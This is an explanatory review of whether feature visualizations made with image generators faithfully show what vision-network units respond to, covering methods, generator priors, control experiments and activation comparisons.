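# Do feature visualizations made with image generators show what a neural network unit responds to?

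## What is a generator-based feature visualization, and when is it faithful?

A feature visualization is a synthetic image that makes one chosen part of a vision network (a neural network that takes images as input) respond strongly. Researchers make such images to learn what that part detects. In a generator-based feature visualization, the image comes from a second network, an image generator trained on real images to produce new ones. Researchers search only the images this generator can produce for one that causes a strong response. The results often look like photographs, which makes them easy to interpret but also makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture the studied network responds to and which parts the generator added.

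### Units, activation and selectivity

A vision network takes in an image as a grid of pixel color values and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. A unit is a single neuron in a layer, a channel, or a learned feature. A channel is a pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image, and a learned feature is a combination of neurons that a separate training procedure identifies. For a given image x, the unit outputs a single number, its activation s(x).

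CaffeNet is an eight-layer network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled pictures. Its last layer has one unit for each category. A photograph of a lawn mower should give the lawn mower unit a high activation, a tractor perhaps a middling one, and a teacup a low one. The unit's selectivity is its pattern of activation over all images, and its natural exemplars are the photographs that activate it most.

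The simplest way to study a unit is to look at the natural images that activate it most, but these may not reveal which of their contents matter. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with lawn mowers. They usually stand on grass, and if every top photograph has grass in the background, nobody can tell from the photographs alone whether it contributes to the activation. An image built from scratch to activate the unit looks like better evidence, because if grass appears in it, the unit probably responds to grass. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an illustrated article that shaped much of the later practice, describes the general advantage as separating what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause.

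But this argument works only if nothing except the unit could have put the grass there. A generator trained to imitate ImageNet photographs could have added it too, because its training images include many lawn mowers on lawns.

### Activation maximization in pixels

The original form of the search uses no generator. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced it in 2009 under the name activation maximization, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) recount in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. It starts from an image of random noise. Backpropagation, the procedure that normally computes how to adjust a network's weights, computes instead how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The search then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

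x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂s/∂x

Here ε is the step size, and the network's weights stay fixed. After many repetitions the activation is high, but the image is usually unrecognizable. In the survey's example, a search for an image that activates CaffeNet's bell pepper unit ends in fine-grained colored noise, which the network classifies as a bell pepper. Starting from a photograph does not help much. The search can make the network label a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich while barely changing how it looks.

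Images resembling photographs make up a vanishing share of all possible images, and nothing in the formula favors them. *Feature Visualization* adds a mechanical cause. Many networks shrink their internal maps by skipping positions (strided convolution) or merging neighboring ones (pooling), and both operations leave a checkerboard pattern in the computed pixel changes. The article says its authors do not fully understand why the noise forms.

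Researchers first tried corrections designed by hand. They penalized differences between neighboring pixels, blurred the image at each step, or shifted and rotated it slightly so that only patterns that survive such changes could build up. These corrections improved textures and colors, but whole objects mostly did not appear. A bell pepper image, for example, would contain several scattered shiny green fragments, because adding another fragment raises the activation more easily than forming one complete pepper does.

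Two studies from 2019 suggest that the noise reflects patterns the network uses, rather than an error of the search. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) took training photographs, picked a wrong category for each at random, and changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned that category. They then trained a new classifier on these images with the wrong labels, all of which looked mistaken to a person. The new classifier still reached good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labeled test photographs, so the invisible pixel changes must have carried real information about the categories.

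In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran the same plain activation maximization, without any penalty or blurring, on units in ordinary networks and in networks trained to withstand small worst-case changes to their input. In the ordinary networks, the images looked meaningless or barely differed from the starting point. In the robustly trained networks, the images showed recognizable features, which also appeared in the test photographs that activated those units most. The unnatural look therefore depends at least partly on the network under study. Neither this experiment nor that of Ilyas and colleagues used a generator, and the latter did not involve feature visualization at all. Both are still relevant to the choice to use a generator, because a filter that removes every unnatural pattern may also remove some of what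 the unit responds to.

### The 2016 deep generator method

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the handmade corrections with a generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox had earlier trained to run part of CaffeNet in reverse. CaffeNet's sixth layer, fc6, turns a photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, called the code, and the generator turns the code back into an image. It was trained to match the original photograph pixel by pixel, to match the features that a network computes from the photograph, and to produce images that another network, the discriminator, would mistake for real photographs. Training against a discriminator is the principle behind generative adversarial networks (GANs).

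With the generator G finished and its weights frozen, a search for an image of the lawn mower unit runs as follows.

1. The search begins with a code z, a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. The generator turns the code into an image, G(z).
3. The image enters the target network, whose weights are also frozen, and the lawn mower unit outputs its activation, s(G(z)).
4. Backpropagation computes how the activation depends on each pixel, and continues back through the generator to find how it depends on each number in the code.
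5. The search changes the code by a small step that raises the activation, and returns to step 2.

Only the code ever changes. Written as an objective, the search looks for

z* = arg max over z of [ s(G(z)) − λ‖z‖ ]

where ‖z‖ is the length of the code and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes long codes. Nguyen and colleagues found that a small value, λ = 0.005, worked best. They also clipped each number in the code to the range between zero and three standard deviations, which they estimated from the codes of real photographs. This kept the search near codes that the generator had some experience with, and it improved the pictures substantially.

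The noise disappears because the generator restricts how each step can change the image. Let g be the list of pixel changes that would raise the activation fastest, and let J be the table of how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. Ignoring the penalty, one small step in the code with step size ε changes the image by approximately ε·J·Jᵀ·g, whereas a step in pixel space would change it by ε·g. The extra factor J·Jᵀ removes any part of g that no small change in the code can produce. If fine speckle would excite the lawn mower unit but the generator cannot add speckle, the step leaves the speckle out, even though the unit still responds to it. The step instead makes a coordinated change to many pixels, such as making a wheel rounder.

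Several choices in the method improved how the images looked. The researchers tried random settings for the penalty, the step size and the number of steps, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They reported no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognizable it was. They also compared generators that invert different layers of CaffeNet. Codes from the lower, convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while codes from fc6, where each number depends on the whole image, produced coherent objects.

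Picture quality was also best when the target was CaffeNet, worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet, two networks with different designs. The obvious explanation is that the code consists of CaffeNet's own features, which makes it easy to find a code that activates a CaffeNet unit. The researchers also suggested that the greater depth of the other networks may weaken the gradients. Under either explanation, a sharper picture for one network than for another is poor evidence that the first has learned sharper concepts. In the same paper, the researchers also tested networks trained on scrambled, recolored and blurred photographs to find out how much the generator determines the result.

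### Later generators

Methods since 2016 differ mainly in what the generator can draw and which of its inputs the search can change. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) kept the fc6 code but replaced the simple penalty with a learned model of which codes are realistic. It also added noise at each step, because the earlier method kept returning nearly the same composition. BigGAN, a later GAN, takes a category and a list of random numbers instead of fc6 features. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* uses this kind of generator to target regions of the human brain, with a model predicting their responses. The search first generates 100 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories and keeps the best categories, then adjusts only the random numbers. When gradients are unavailable, as with living neurons, researchers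 propose codes by trial and selection, as in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019).

Diffusion models draw an image by starting from noise and removing it over many steps, usually guided by text. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, carry the gradient back through all these steps and adjust both the starting noise and the numerical form of the text, which they adjust separately for each step. *Diffexplainer* (2024) and *DEXTER* (2025) optimize only the text input, and *UNBOX* (2026) rewrites a prompt in ordinary words, using only the score the target network returns. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave the text out and push the image toward higher activation at each denoising step. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026), another study of brain responses, shifts an existing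 image's code toward a precomputed direction and has a frozen diffusion model render the result, without a separate search for each image. A search over text input alone can reach only images that some text can steer the model to draw, so its range is narrower than that of a search that also adjusts the starting noise.

### What the search favors

All these methods weigh the activation against how plausible the image is. Nguyen and colleagues first expressed this trade-off in terms of probability in the *Plug & Play* paper. They multiplied p(x), the probability of the image among natural images, by p(y|x), the probability that the classifier assigns to the chosen category y, so an image has to score well on both.

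Zhou and colleagues derive a version that works for any unit. Suppose one wants a collection of images whose average activation reaches some target level, and wants that collection to differ as little as possible from natural images, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The unique solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β·s(x))

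where β grows with the target level. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the images that the search favors are those with a high value of

log p(x) + β·s(x)

The first term is the generator prior, the preference for some images over others that a search gets from its generator. The second term comes from the unit. The researcher sets the relative weight of the two terms, directly or indirectly, through β.

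The 2016 method fits this form only loosely. Its generator does not define a probability for each image, as its inventors point out. The method instead penalizes the code, and the *Plug & Play* paper interprets this penalty as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior centered on zero. Dividing the 2016 objective by λ gives −‖z‖ + s(G(z))/λ, so 1/λ acts as β, and a light penalty corresponds to a large β. Most of the limits on the method's images therefore come from the clipping and from the generator being able to produce only some images.

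Two invented images illustrate what follows from the formula. Image A shows a red lawn mower on a lawn. It is quite typical of photographs, with log p = −10, and it gives the lawn mower unit an activation of 8. Image B is a dense tiling of wheel rims and grille slats in odd colors. Hardly any photograph looks like it, so log p = −25, but it gives the unit an activation of 12.

| β | Image A: −10 + 8β | Image B: −25 + 12β | Favored image |
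|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −25 | A |
| 1 | −2 | −13 | A |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | A |
| 3.75 | 20 | 20 | tie |
| 5 | 30 | 35 | B |

The two scores are equal when 15 = 4β, or β = 3.75. Below that value the search favors the lawn mower, and above it the tiling. The unit's activations are the same in every row, 8 for the lawn mower and 12 for the tiling. Yet a researcher who saw only the winning image at β = 3 would describe the unit as a lawn mower detector, and one who saw only the winner at β = 5 might call it a detector of repeated metal parts.

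Changing the generator has the same effect as changing β. If a less restrictive generator gave image B a log p of −16 and left A at −10, the visualization would switch from A to B at β = 1.5. If the generator cannot produce B, then p(B) is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and no value of β will make the visualization show B.

Some methods sample from the distribution q instead of finding its highest point, so both images can appear. B is then exp(4β − 15) times as likely as A, which is about 1/20 at β = 3 and about 150 at β = 5. Sampling makes the change from A to B gradual, but the result still depends on β and the generator. Zhou and colleagues point out that in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, the best-scoring image can be quite unlike the distribution's typical members. Sampling does address this problem.

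### Invented structure and hidden structure

A visualization is faithful when its visible content matches what drives the unit, without adding or omitting anything important. The example fails in both ways.

*Invented structure* is visible content that the generator supplied and that the unit does not respond to. For example, if replacing the lawn in image A with gravel left the activation at 8, the lawn would be there only because log p is higher for lawn mowers on grass. A reader who concluded that the unit detects grass would be wrong. If the activation fell to 5 instead, the grass would not be invented structure, because the unit would be responding to it.

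*Hidden structure* is content that drives the unit but that the search left out, either because the prior penalized it too heavily or because the generator could not produce it. When β is below 3.75, the tiling in image B is hidden. A reader who sees only image A cannot tell that the tiling exists, and may also assume that 8 is close to the unit's maximum.

Editing the generated image and measuring the activation again is enough to find invented structure. Finding hidden structure requires a search beyond the generator, because editing image A will not reliably lead to image B. One can search pixel space directly, look through a large set of photographs, or use a different kind of generator.

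Researchers have warned from early on that a generator's prior can add content to an image and can hide what the network responds to. *Feature Visualization* arranges the methods on a scale from no restriction to natural exemplars, and places learned generators near the exemplars. They give the most photorealistic images, but it may be unclear what came from the network and what from the prior. The 2019 survey repeats this warning, even though all three of its authors had worked on the 2016 method and one had led that work. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the priors people impose on explanations conceal predictive patterns that ordinary networks use, and Zhou and colleagues name the same risk as a limitation of their own diffusion method. Augustin and colleagues write that their search can find any problematic case within the wide but limited range of images that the diffusion model can generate.

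*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) describes an experiment that recorded from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys and used two generators at once to search for images that made the cells fire strongly. DeePSim, the family of generators behind the 2016 method, tends to produce textures, while BigGAN tends to produce whole objects and does not readily produce a scene without one. At one recording site, the DeePSim search ended at a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search at a bird-like creature on grass. The cells fired about equally to both. A similar curved edge runs along the bird's neck, so the rest of the bird and the grass may well be structure that BigGAN added and the cells did not need. With BigGAN alone, the researchers probably would not have learned that a bare curve was enough. This is a single case in biological cells,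 but the same reasoning applies to a unit in an artificial network, because it also gives only one number for each image.

### What a reader may want from a visualization

People judge these images by at least four standards, and an image that meets one of them can fail the others.

High activation is the easiest criterion to measure. One feeds the image to the network and compares the unit's activation with its activation for the photographs that excite it most, or for a pixel-space optimum, an image found by adjusting pixels directly. The noise that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper meets this criterion, but a person can learn almost nothing from it.

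Researchers introduced generators to make feature visualizations resemble photographs. This resemblance makes an image readable, but it is a property of the image alone, so one can assess it without running the target network. Zhou and colleagues, who use natural images as their reference, insist that interpretability and visual realism are different.

Correctly identifying the cause of a response is closest to what most researchers hope for, and generator-based images have sometimes done this. The 2019 survey applied the 2016 method to a network that writes captions, searching for images that would make it output a sentence about a bird sitting on a branch. The resulting images showed branches but no birds. When the bird was erased from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network still reported a bird. This confirmed what the visualization had suggested, that branches were sufficient.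 The target was a whole sentence and not a single unit, but generating an image and then testing the network on an altered photograph applies equally well to units.

Predicting responses to new images requires more, because it concerns the unit's selectivity over the whole range, including the many images that activate it weakly. A single image that maximizes the unit's activation may reveal little about the rest of that range. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose visualization, made without a generator, looked like the top of a dog's head. In a set of visualizations made to differ from one another, some lacked eyes but still had fur texture. The photographs that activated the unit supported this, and they included one of a spoon with the color and texture of dog fur. Another unit in the same article responded to cats, foxes and cars. An image of a cat's face would show one real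 cause of that unit's activation but would not help a reader predict its response to cars.

The last two standards can also conflict in the opposite direction. Suppose again that the grass in image A is invented. Someone who believes that the unit responds to lawn mowers on grass will still predict its activation well on ordinary photographs, because mowers and lawns nearly always appear together in them. The error shows only on pictures of one without the other, such as a mower on a showroom floor or an empty lawn.

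## Does the realism come from the unit or from the generator?

The lawn under a generated lawn mower may come from the lawn mower unit or from the generator, and we can't tell which from the image alone. The same is true of everything that makes these images look like photographs, including complete objects, natural colors and sharp detail. Nguyen and colleagues investigated this in the 2016 paper that introduced the method. They kept the generator fixed and changed what the units had learned, so any difference between the images had to come from the target network.

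### Networks trained on altered photographs

The researchers trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 categories. The first 1,000 were the ordinary ImageNet categories, and the other 1,000 contained altered ImageNet photographs. For one network, they cut each photograph into quarters and joined the quarters in a random order. For another, they reordered the color channels so that red areas became green, green areas became blue and blue areas became red. For the third, they blurred the photographs.

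They then searched for images that activate the output units for both groups of categories, using the same generator, trained on unaltered photographs. For the ordinary categories, the images often showed coherent objects with realistic colors and sharp textures. For the altered categories, they showed cut-up objects, shifted colors or washed-out detail, depending on the network. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the images closely reflect what the units learned, and that the prior is not the only source of these properties.

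The images for the two groups in the experiment looked different, so the generator does not turn every unit's preference into a normal-looking photograph. The experiment also shows that this generator can produce images of shuffled, recolored and blurred objects.

The experiment does not show that everything in an image comes from the unit. The search favors images with a high value of log p(x) + β·s(x). For example, a hypothetical unit that learned blurred lawn mowers might have an activation of 3 for a sharp mower, with log p = −10, and 9 for a blurred mower on a blurred lawn, with log p = −22. The two images score equally at β = 2, and above that value the search returns the blurred one, as in the experiment. If the unit does not respond to the lawn, removing the lawn leaves the activation at 9 but lowers log p to −24. The version with the lawn then scores two points higher at every value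 of β, so the lawn stays in the picture.

The experiment could therefore reveal a generator that overrides a unit's preference, but not one that fills in parts of the image that don't affect the unit's response. This filling in is how invented structure arises, and editing the generated images could have exposed it. The experiment also doesn't test speckle and other patterns that this generator cannot draw, because all three alterations left pictures that it could draw.

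### Complete objects

Nguyen and colleagues also took the generated images as evidence that CaffeNet's last layer captures an object's overall structure, because the images for its output units frequently showed complete objects. Earlier research, some of it their own, had suggested that classifiers often ignore overall shape and learn only local cues such as color and texture. They cited the altered-photograph experiment to argue that the structure in the images does not come from the prior.

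The way the control networks were trained weakens that argument. An ordinary mower and a mower with shuffled quarters consist of nearly the same pieces, so a network has to tell the two categories apart by the arrangement of the pieces, or perhaps by the straight seams where the quarters meet. CaffeNet was never trained to make this distinction. The control network's ordinary units were therefore under more training pressure to encode arrangement than CaffeNet's units were, so complete objects in their images are weak evidence about CaffeNet.

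The same reasoning limits what the color and blur results show. In each network, the alteration was the main difference between the two groups of categories, so training favored strong responses to it. The experiment shows that strong preferences affecting the whole image can appear in the generated images despite the generator's prior. A weaker preference, such as one for a slightly unusual texture, might add too little activation to outweigh the prior.

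The generator evidently contributes too, since the generators that invert CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced repeated fragments for the same target network. Complete objects therefore seem to depend on both a unit that responds strongly to them, though not necessarily most strongly, and a generator that produces them easily.

### Unusual views

Many of the images showed atypical views of their category. Dog units often produced patches of fur instead of a dog standing on four legs, and a school bus might appear off to one side. This could have been a defect of the method, or the units might really respond to such views.

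To find out, Nguyen and colleagues chose five categories with this problem: school bus, tabby cat, Irish terrier, hartebeest (an African antelope) and cup. They moved each category's canonical photographs, such as those of a whole bus or a standing dog, into a separate new category. They then used data augmentation, which makes varied copies of photographs, to bring all ten categories up to the usual size of about 1,300 images, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 categories.

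Units trained on the canonical photographs produced canonical images. These showed an entire school bus with wheels and windows, a terrier on its feet, and a tabby standing and facing forward. Units trained on the remaining photographs produced images like the earlier odd ones. The researchers also reported how many of the original training photographs were canonical for these five categories and for five others whose generated images had usually looked canonical from the start.

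| Images usually not canonical | Canonical training photographs | Images often canonical | Canonical training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling (a finch) | 49% |

These percentages alone cannot separate the unit's contribution from the generator's, because the generator also learned from ImageNet. If only 2% of the school bus photographs show the bus in a canonical view, both networks had few such photographs to learn from. The retraining is much better evidence. With the same generator, the search produced whole buses once a unit had learned from photographs of whole buses. The generator could therefore draw whole buses even when the earlier search did not produce them.

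However, the new categories were unusually uniform. Two percent of 1,300 is 26, so the canonical school bus category must have consisted mostly of varied copies of about two dozen photographs. A unit that learns such a category probably has a much narrower preference than most units. The percentages also separate the groups less clearly than the extremes suggest, since cup and joystick are only one point apart but fall in different groups. The researchers compared only ten categories, and they grouped them by how the visualizations looked.

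Even so, the experiment supports the view that a patch of fur in these images need not mean the search failed to find the dog. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the unit has learned from varied photographs, with no single pose common to most of them. They call for methods that visualize each type of image separately.

### Networks with too little training or too little data

Nguyen and colleagues trained a CaffeNet from scratch and visualized its units every 10,000 training steps. The images started blurry and became clearer as the network's accuracy rose over roughly the first 200,000 steps. If the generator alone made the images realistic, the barely trained network should have given images as good as those from the fully trained one.

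The images for the swimming trunks unit also changed in content, from people against a blue ocean early in training to the garment itself by about 300,000 steps. The generator stayed the same, so it cannot by itself explain this change. The unit probably responded at first to the places where people wear swimming trunks. Comparing two states of the same unit gives better evidence about the background than the final images alone.

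The researchers also trained two networks on so little data that the networks overfitted, meaning they learned their training photographs perfectly but did poorly on new ones. All three networks in this comparison received the same number of training updates.

| Share of ImageNet used | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 20.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 31.5% |
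| 100% | 79.5% | 57.4% |

The images for the two overfitted networks were recognizable but worse than those for the third. Nguyen and colleagues took this as evidence that image quality reflects how well a network generalizes, and that the generator also works for networks that are not well trained.

The loss of quality must come from the target networks, but their units had not necessarily learned less realistic features. A poorly trained network's gradients may guide the search less well. A network with 20.2% accuracy still gave recognizable images. The generator may have supplied much of what made them recognizable, or the units may have learned a good deal about the objects, since this network classified all its training photographs correctly.

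The link between quality and accuracy also disappeared among the output units of a single network, where the least accurate units gave images as good as the most accurate ones. A clear image is therefore not evidence that a unit classifies well. The researchers attribute the low accuracy of some units to near-duplicate categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which a network can confuse even if it has learned what both look like.

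### Image quality and activation

Nguyen and colleagues report, in a single sentence without figures, that they saw no correlation between how recognizable an image was and how strongly it activated the unit. This also bears on where the realism comes from. If images looked realistic mainly because the units respond more strongly to realistic input, the more recognizable images should tend to produce higher activations.

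The finding is limited because every image came from a search that had already raised the activation, and every image was one that a generator could produce. The images therefore differed less from one another, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The finding also does not contradict the altered-photograph experiment, because a blurred image can strongly activate a unit that learned from blurred photographs, even though it is less recognizable than a sharp one.

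In the conference's published peer reviews, one reviewer of Nguyen and colleagues questioned this sentence. The reviewer asked why more recognizable images should be a better way to understand a unit if recognizability is unrelated to its activation. Older, unrecognizable images might even give higher activations, because the older methods restrict the search less. The reviewer noted that the researchers had not answered this question and added an example from biology. The sound that most excites a grasshopper's auditory neuron does not occur in the animal's natural environment. The reviewer argued that understanding such a neuron requires knowing how its responses relate to the sounds that do occur there.

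This objection is strong against using realism as a measure of progress, but weaker against the method itself. A researcher who wants to know how a unit behaves on photographs has reason to prefer natural-looking images, even if they activate it less. But the researcher then has to show that the visible content causes the response, and being able to recognize that content does not show this. Another reviewer asked what the generated images offer beyond the dataset photographs that activate a unit most. Both reviewers still praised the images, and a third called the paper the best they had reviewed in that round.

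Choosing the settings that gave the best-looking images also added realism, separately from both networks. Zhou and colleagues illustrate how much the choice of target activation can affect how natural the results are, using a toy problem with points on a plane instead of images. When they raised the required average activation of the generated points from 5 to 7, the distance between these points' distribution and the original one grew from 0.15 to 0.51, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). However, selection for good looks cannot easily explain the altered-photograph results, because it works against shuffled and blurred images.

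The images could also have looked realistic because the generator was reproducing its training photographs or small variations of them, as one reviewer of the paper worried. Nguyen and colleagues compared a sample of generated images with the most similar training photographs of the same category, measuring similarity both in pixels and in the features of each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no evidence of memorization, so the generator is unlikely to have copied entire photographs. It could still have learned typical backgrounds or combinations of objects, which doesn't require copying any one picture.

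### How the results were judged and how far they extend

The researchers judged all these images by eye. They arranged training photographs and generated images in grids and described what the images often showed. They did not report how many images showed the alteration, or ask independent raters to guess which images belonged to the altered categories. The differences they describe are large, so viewers would probably agree on the general result. But readers cannot tell from a general impression how often the method failed, or whether a slight preference would have been visible.

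The altered-photograph and canonical-view experiments both used output units, and the altered-photograph experiment is hard to extend to hidden units. Each output unit corresponds to a category, so that category's training photographs show what the unit's images should look like. Hidden units contribute to both ordinary and altered categories, and nobody knows in advance which ones respond to the alteration.

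For hidden units, Nguyen and colleagues instead compared the generated images with labels that people had given the units based on real photographs. An existing method covers parts of each photograph to find the region that drives a unit, and people then name what these regions have in common. For several units in the fifth layer of a scene-recognition network, the researchers interpreted the generated images the same way. For a unit that people had associated with television screens, the images also showed people on television. This check is valuable because the photographs do not depend on the generator. But the researchers made the comparison themselves, and they found that their method drew human and animal faces poorly for hidden units of CaffeNet. One reviewer found the images for intermediate layers as hard to interpret as those of an older method.

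The target networks in the altered-photograph experiment also had the architecture of CaffeNet, the network whose features serve as the generator's code. Their weights differed because they had learned new categories, but the similar design may make it easier to find codes that activate their units. The paper contains no altered-photograph test on GoogLeNet or ResNet, for which the generator gave poorer images. A reviewer objected that users might have to train a new generator for each architecture. The missing test also matters for faithfulness, because nobody knows whether the altered features would appear as clearly when the generator suits the target network less well.

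In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues answer the warning about misleading priors by noting that their generator, surprisingly, could also draw blurry, cut-up and recolored pictures. This shows that the generator has a wide range, but not what it adds to the pictures within that range. The survey also suggests using the color result to find software bugs. If a bug had reordered the color channels during training, the visualizations could have strange colors. But if the same bug also reorders the channels of every image during the search, the two changes cancel and the visualization looks normal.

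### Later tests with other generators

No published study appears to have repeated the altered-photograph experiment with a later GAN such as BigGAN or with a diffusion model. The 2016 result therefore applies directly only to the generator used at the time. A few later experiments test related ideas.

*Diffexplainer* tested a planted association by training a ResNet-50 to estimate age from photographs of faces, chosen so that each age group had a different ethnicity. The group from 20 to 29, for example, was East Asian, and the group from 60 to 69 was White. A search through a diffusion model then produced faces that showed the planted pairings. A generator alone is unlikely to produce six such arbitrary pairings, so the classifier must have influenced the images. But the evidence is a set of example pictures, with no matching classifier trained on balanced data for comparison. The paper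 also criticizes the 2016 generator, which kept producing bees for CaffeNet's bee unit, while the diffusion model produced flowers.

*DEXTER* does include a balanced comparison. It trained one classifier on two age groups, 20 to 29 and 50 to 59, with equal numbers of men and women in each. It trained another with more men than women in the younger group and more women than men in the older one. For each category, the method generated 50 images, and a language model turned their captions into a written report. The reports on the biased classifier mentioned the planted imbalance, while those on the balanced one described little or no bias. People rated how well each of the four reports identified the presence or absence of gender bias, and the average ratings were between 3.9 and 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

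This is closer to the logic of 2016, since only the classifier's training changed. However, the raters judged text, and the question told them whether the classifier was biased. The report on the biased older group also included criticism of an emphasis on lighter skin, which the experimenters had not planted. That emphasis could have come from the classifier, the diffusion model or the language model, and the experiment cannot show which.

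A separate test in *DEXTER* was meant to check whether biases in the language model or the diffusion model carry over into the results. It started the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the tiger category. The classifier assigned 76.8% of the resulting images to the intended category, compared with 75.4% without the misleading word, so the search can evidently recover from a bad start. But both conditions used the same diffusion model, so any content that this model tends to add could have appeared in both.

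Augustin and colleagues ran the closest diffusion counterpart to the blur experiment. They searched for images that a network trained to resist small worst-case changes would classify with high confidence and an ordinary network of the same type would not. The search began from a prompt for a photograph but ended with smooth, cartoon-like objects that kept their shape and lost most of their texture. This fits earlier findings that such robust networks rely more on shape. It also shows that a diffusion model trained on a huge collection of images does not make every result look like a photograph. However, the search rewarded disagreement between the two networks, which exaggerates their differences, and it did not maximize a single unit's activation.

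The same researchers then tested some of their findings on real photographs. They had compared a standard ImageNet classifier with one based on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The generated images suggested that the CLIP classifier mistakes waffles for waffle irons, and a spoon on a wooden table for a wooden spoon. The classifier made the same mistakes on matching photographs from a public collection. The diffusion model did not make those photographs, so it cannot have caused the errors.

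Planted features can also provide a known answer for other kinds of generated images. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to respond to 12 hidden triggers. For example, a small smiley face pasted onto almost any photograph made the network report a bullfrog. The researchers compared how well seven existing methods helped people discover the triggers. The best method on average adjusts the internal values of an image generator to find a patch that, when pasted onto photographs, changes how the network classifies them. Its success shows that a generator can help expose a learned association, but the experiment does not test whether the rest of a full image generated for a single unit is faithful.

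## How strongly do generated images activate a unit compared with photographs and pixel-space optima?

If a generator cannot draw something the unit responds to, the search may end at a lower activation than some other image would reach. A low activation can therefore be a sign that the generated image is missing something, but judging whether it is low requires a comparison with photographs or a pixel-space optimum. The activation is almost no help in detecting details the generator invented, because those details leave it unchanged.

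### A goldfish unit

An activation of 40 may be ordinary for one unit and out of reach for another. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, therefore divide an image's activation by the highest activation that any photograph in a large collection produces:

relative activation of x = s(x) / (highest s among the photographs)

Xiao and Kreiman's collection is all 1,431,167 ImageNet images, including the photographs CaffeNet was trained on. The image in it that activates a unit most strongly has a relative activation of 1, and they call any image above 1 a super stimulus. One of their examples is CaffeNet's output unit for goldfish.

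| Image | Activation | Relative activation |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10,000 random photographs | 30.67 | 30.67 / 40.55 ≈ 0.76 |
| Best of all 1,431,167 photographs | 40.55 | 1 |
| Generated image | 72.42 | 72.42 / 40.55 ≈ 1.79 |

The best of 10,000 random photographs activates the unit only three quarters as strongly as the best photograph overall, and the generated image activates it 79% more strongly than the best photograph overall. Both photographs show goldfish.

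For output units, whether an image's relative activation exceeds 1 is a firmer result than how far it exceeds 1. A classifier turns the activations of its 1,000 output units into probabilities with the softmax, a formula that depends only on the differences between those activations. Adding 20 to every output unit's activation would leave all of the network's classifications unchanged, but the generated goldfish's relative activation would drop to 92.42 / 60.55, or about 1.53. The order of the three images would stay the same.

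### Results across seven networks

Xiao and Kreiman developed their method for living neurons, which provide no gradients. When they applied it to network units, they therefore guided the search using only each unit's activation in response to images. They also limited the search to 10,000 image presentations per unit, which is feasible in an animal experiment.

The search used a DeePSim generator that inverts CaffeNet's fc6 layer, as in the 2016 method, and changed the generator's input codes with a genetic algorithm. Each generation had 20 codes. Codes whose images activated the unit more strongly were more likely to become parents. Each new code took its numbers from two parents, and some of those numbers were then changed at random. After 500 generations, the researchers recorded how strongly the best image in the last generation activated the unit.

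The tests covered about 100 units in each of four layers (early, middle, late and output) of seven networks, or roughly 2,800 units. The networks were CaffeNet, two ResNets, three members of the Inception family, and PlacesCNN, which has CaffeNet's design but was trained on photographs of scenes. The table gives the results for the six networks trained on ImageNet. A small p-value means that the advantage of the generated images is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not measure the size of that advantage.

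| Layers | Better than the best of 10,000 random photographs? | Better than the best ImageNet photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet, all four | Yes (p < 10⁻¹⁶) | Yes (p < 10⁻⁹) |
| Inception-v3, early | No clear difference (p = 0.2) | No |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, early | No clear difference (p = 0.09) | No |
| Inception-v4, early | Yes (p < 10⁻⁸) | Yes (p = 0.01) |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, middle | Yes (p < 10⁻⁸) | Yes (p = 2 × 10⁻⁴) |
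| All others | Yes (p < 10⁻⁸) | Yes (p < 10⁻⁹) |

The generated images also beat the best photograph in all four layers of PlacesCNN, although the generator had learned from ImageNet.

In the two early layers where the method failed, it did not even clearly beat 10,000 random photographs. Early units respond to simple patterns, such as edges, in a small patch of the image. More than a million photographs contain so many patches that the best one may already activate a unit almost as strongly as possible, which could explain the failure. The generator may also reproduce some fine patterns poorly. Activations alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but an early position in the network cannot fully explain the failure, because the method did produce super stimuli for CaffeNet's early layer.

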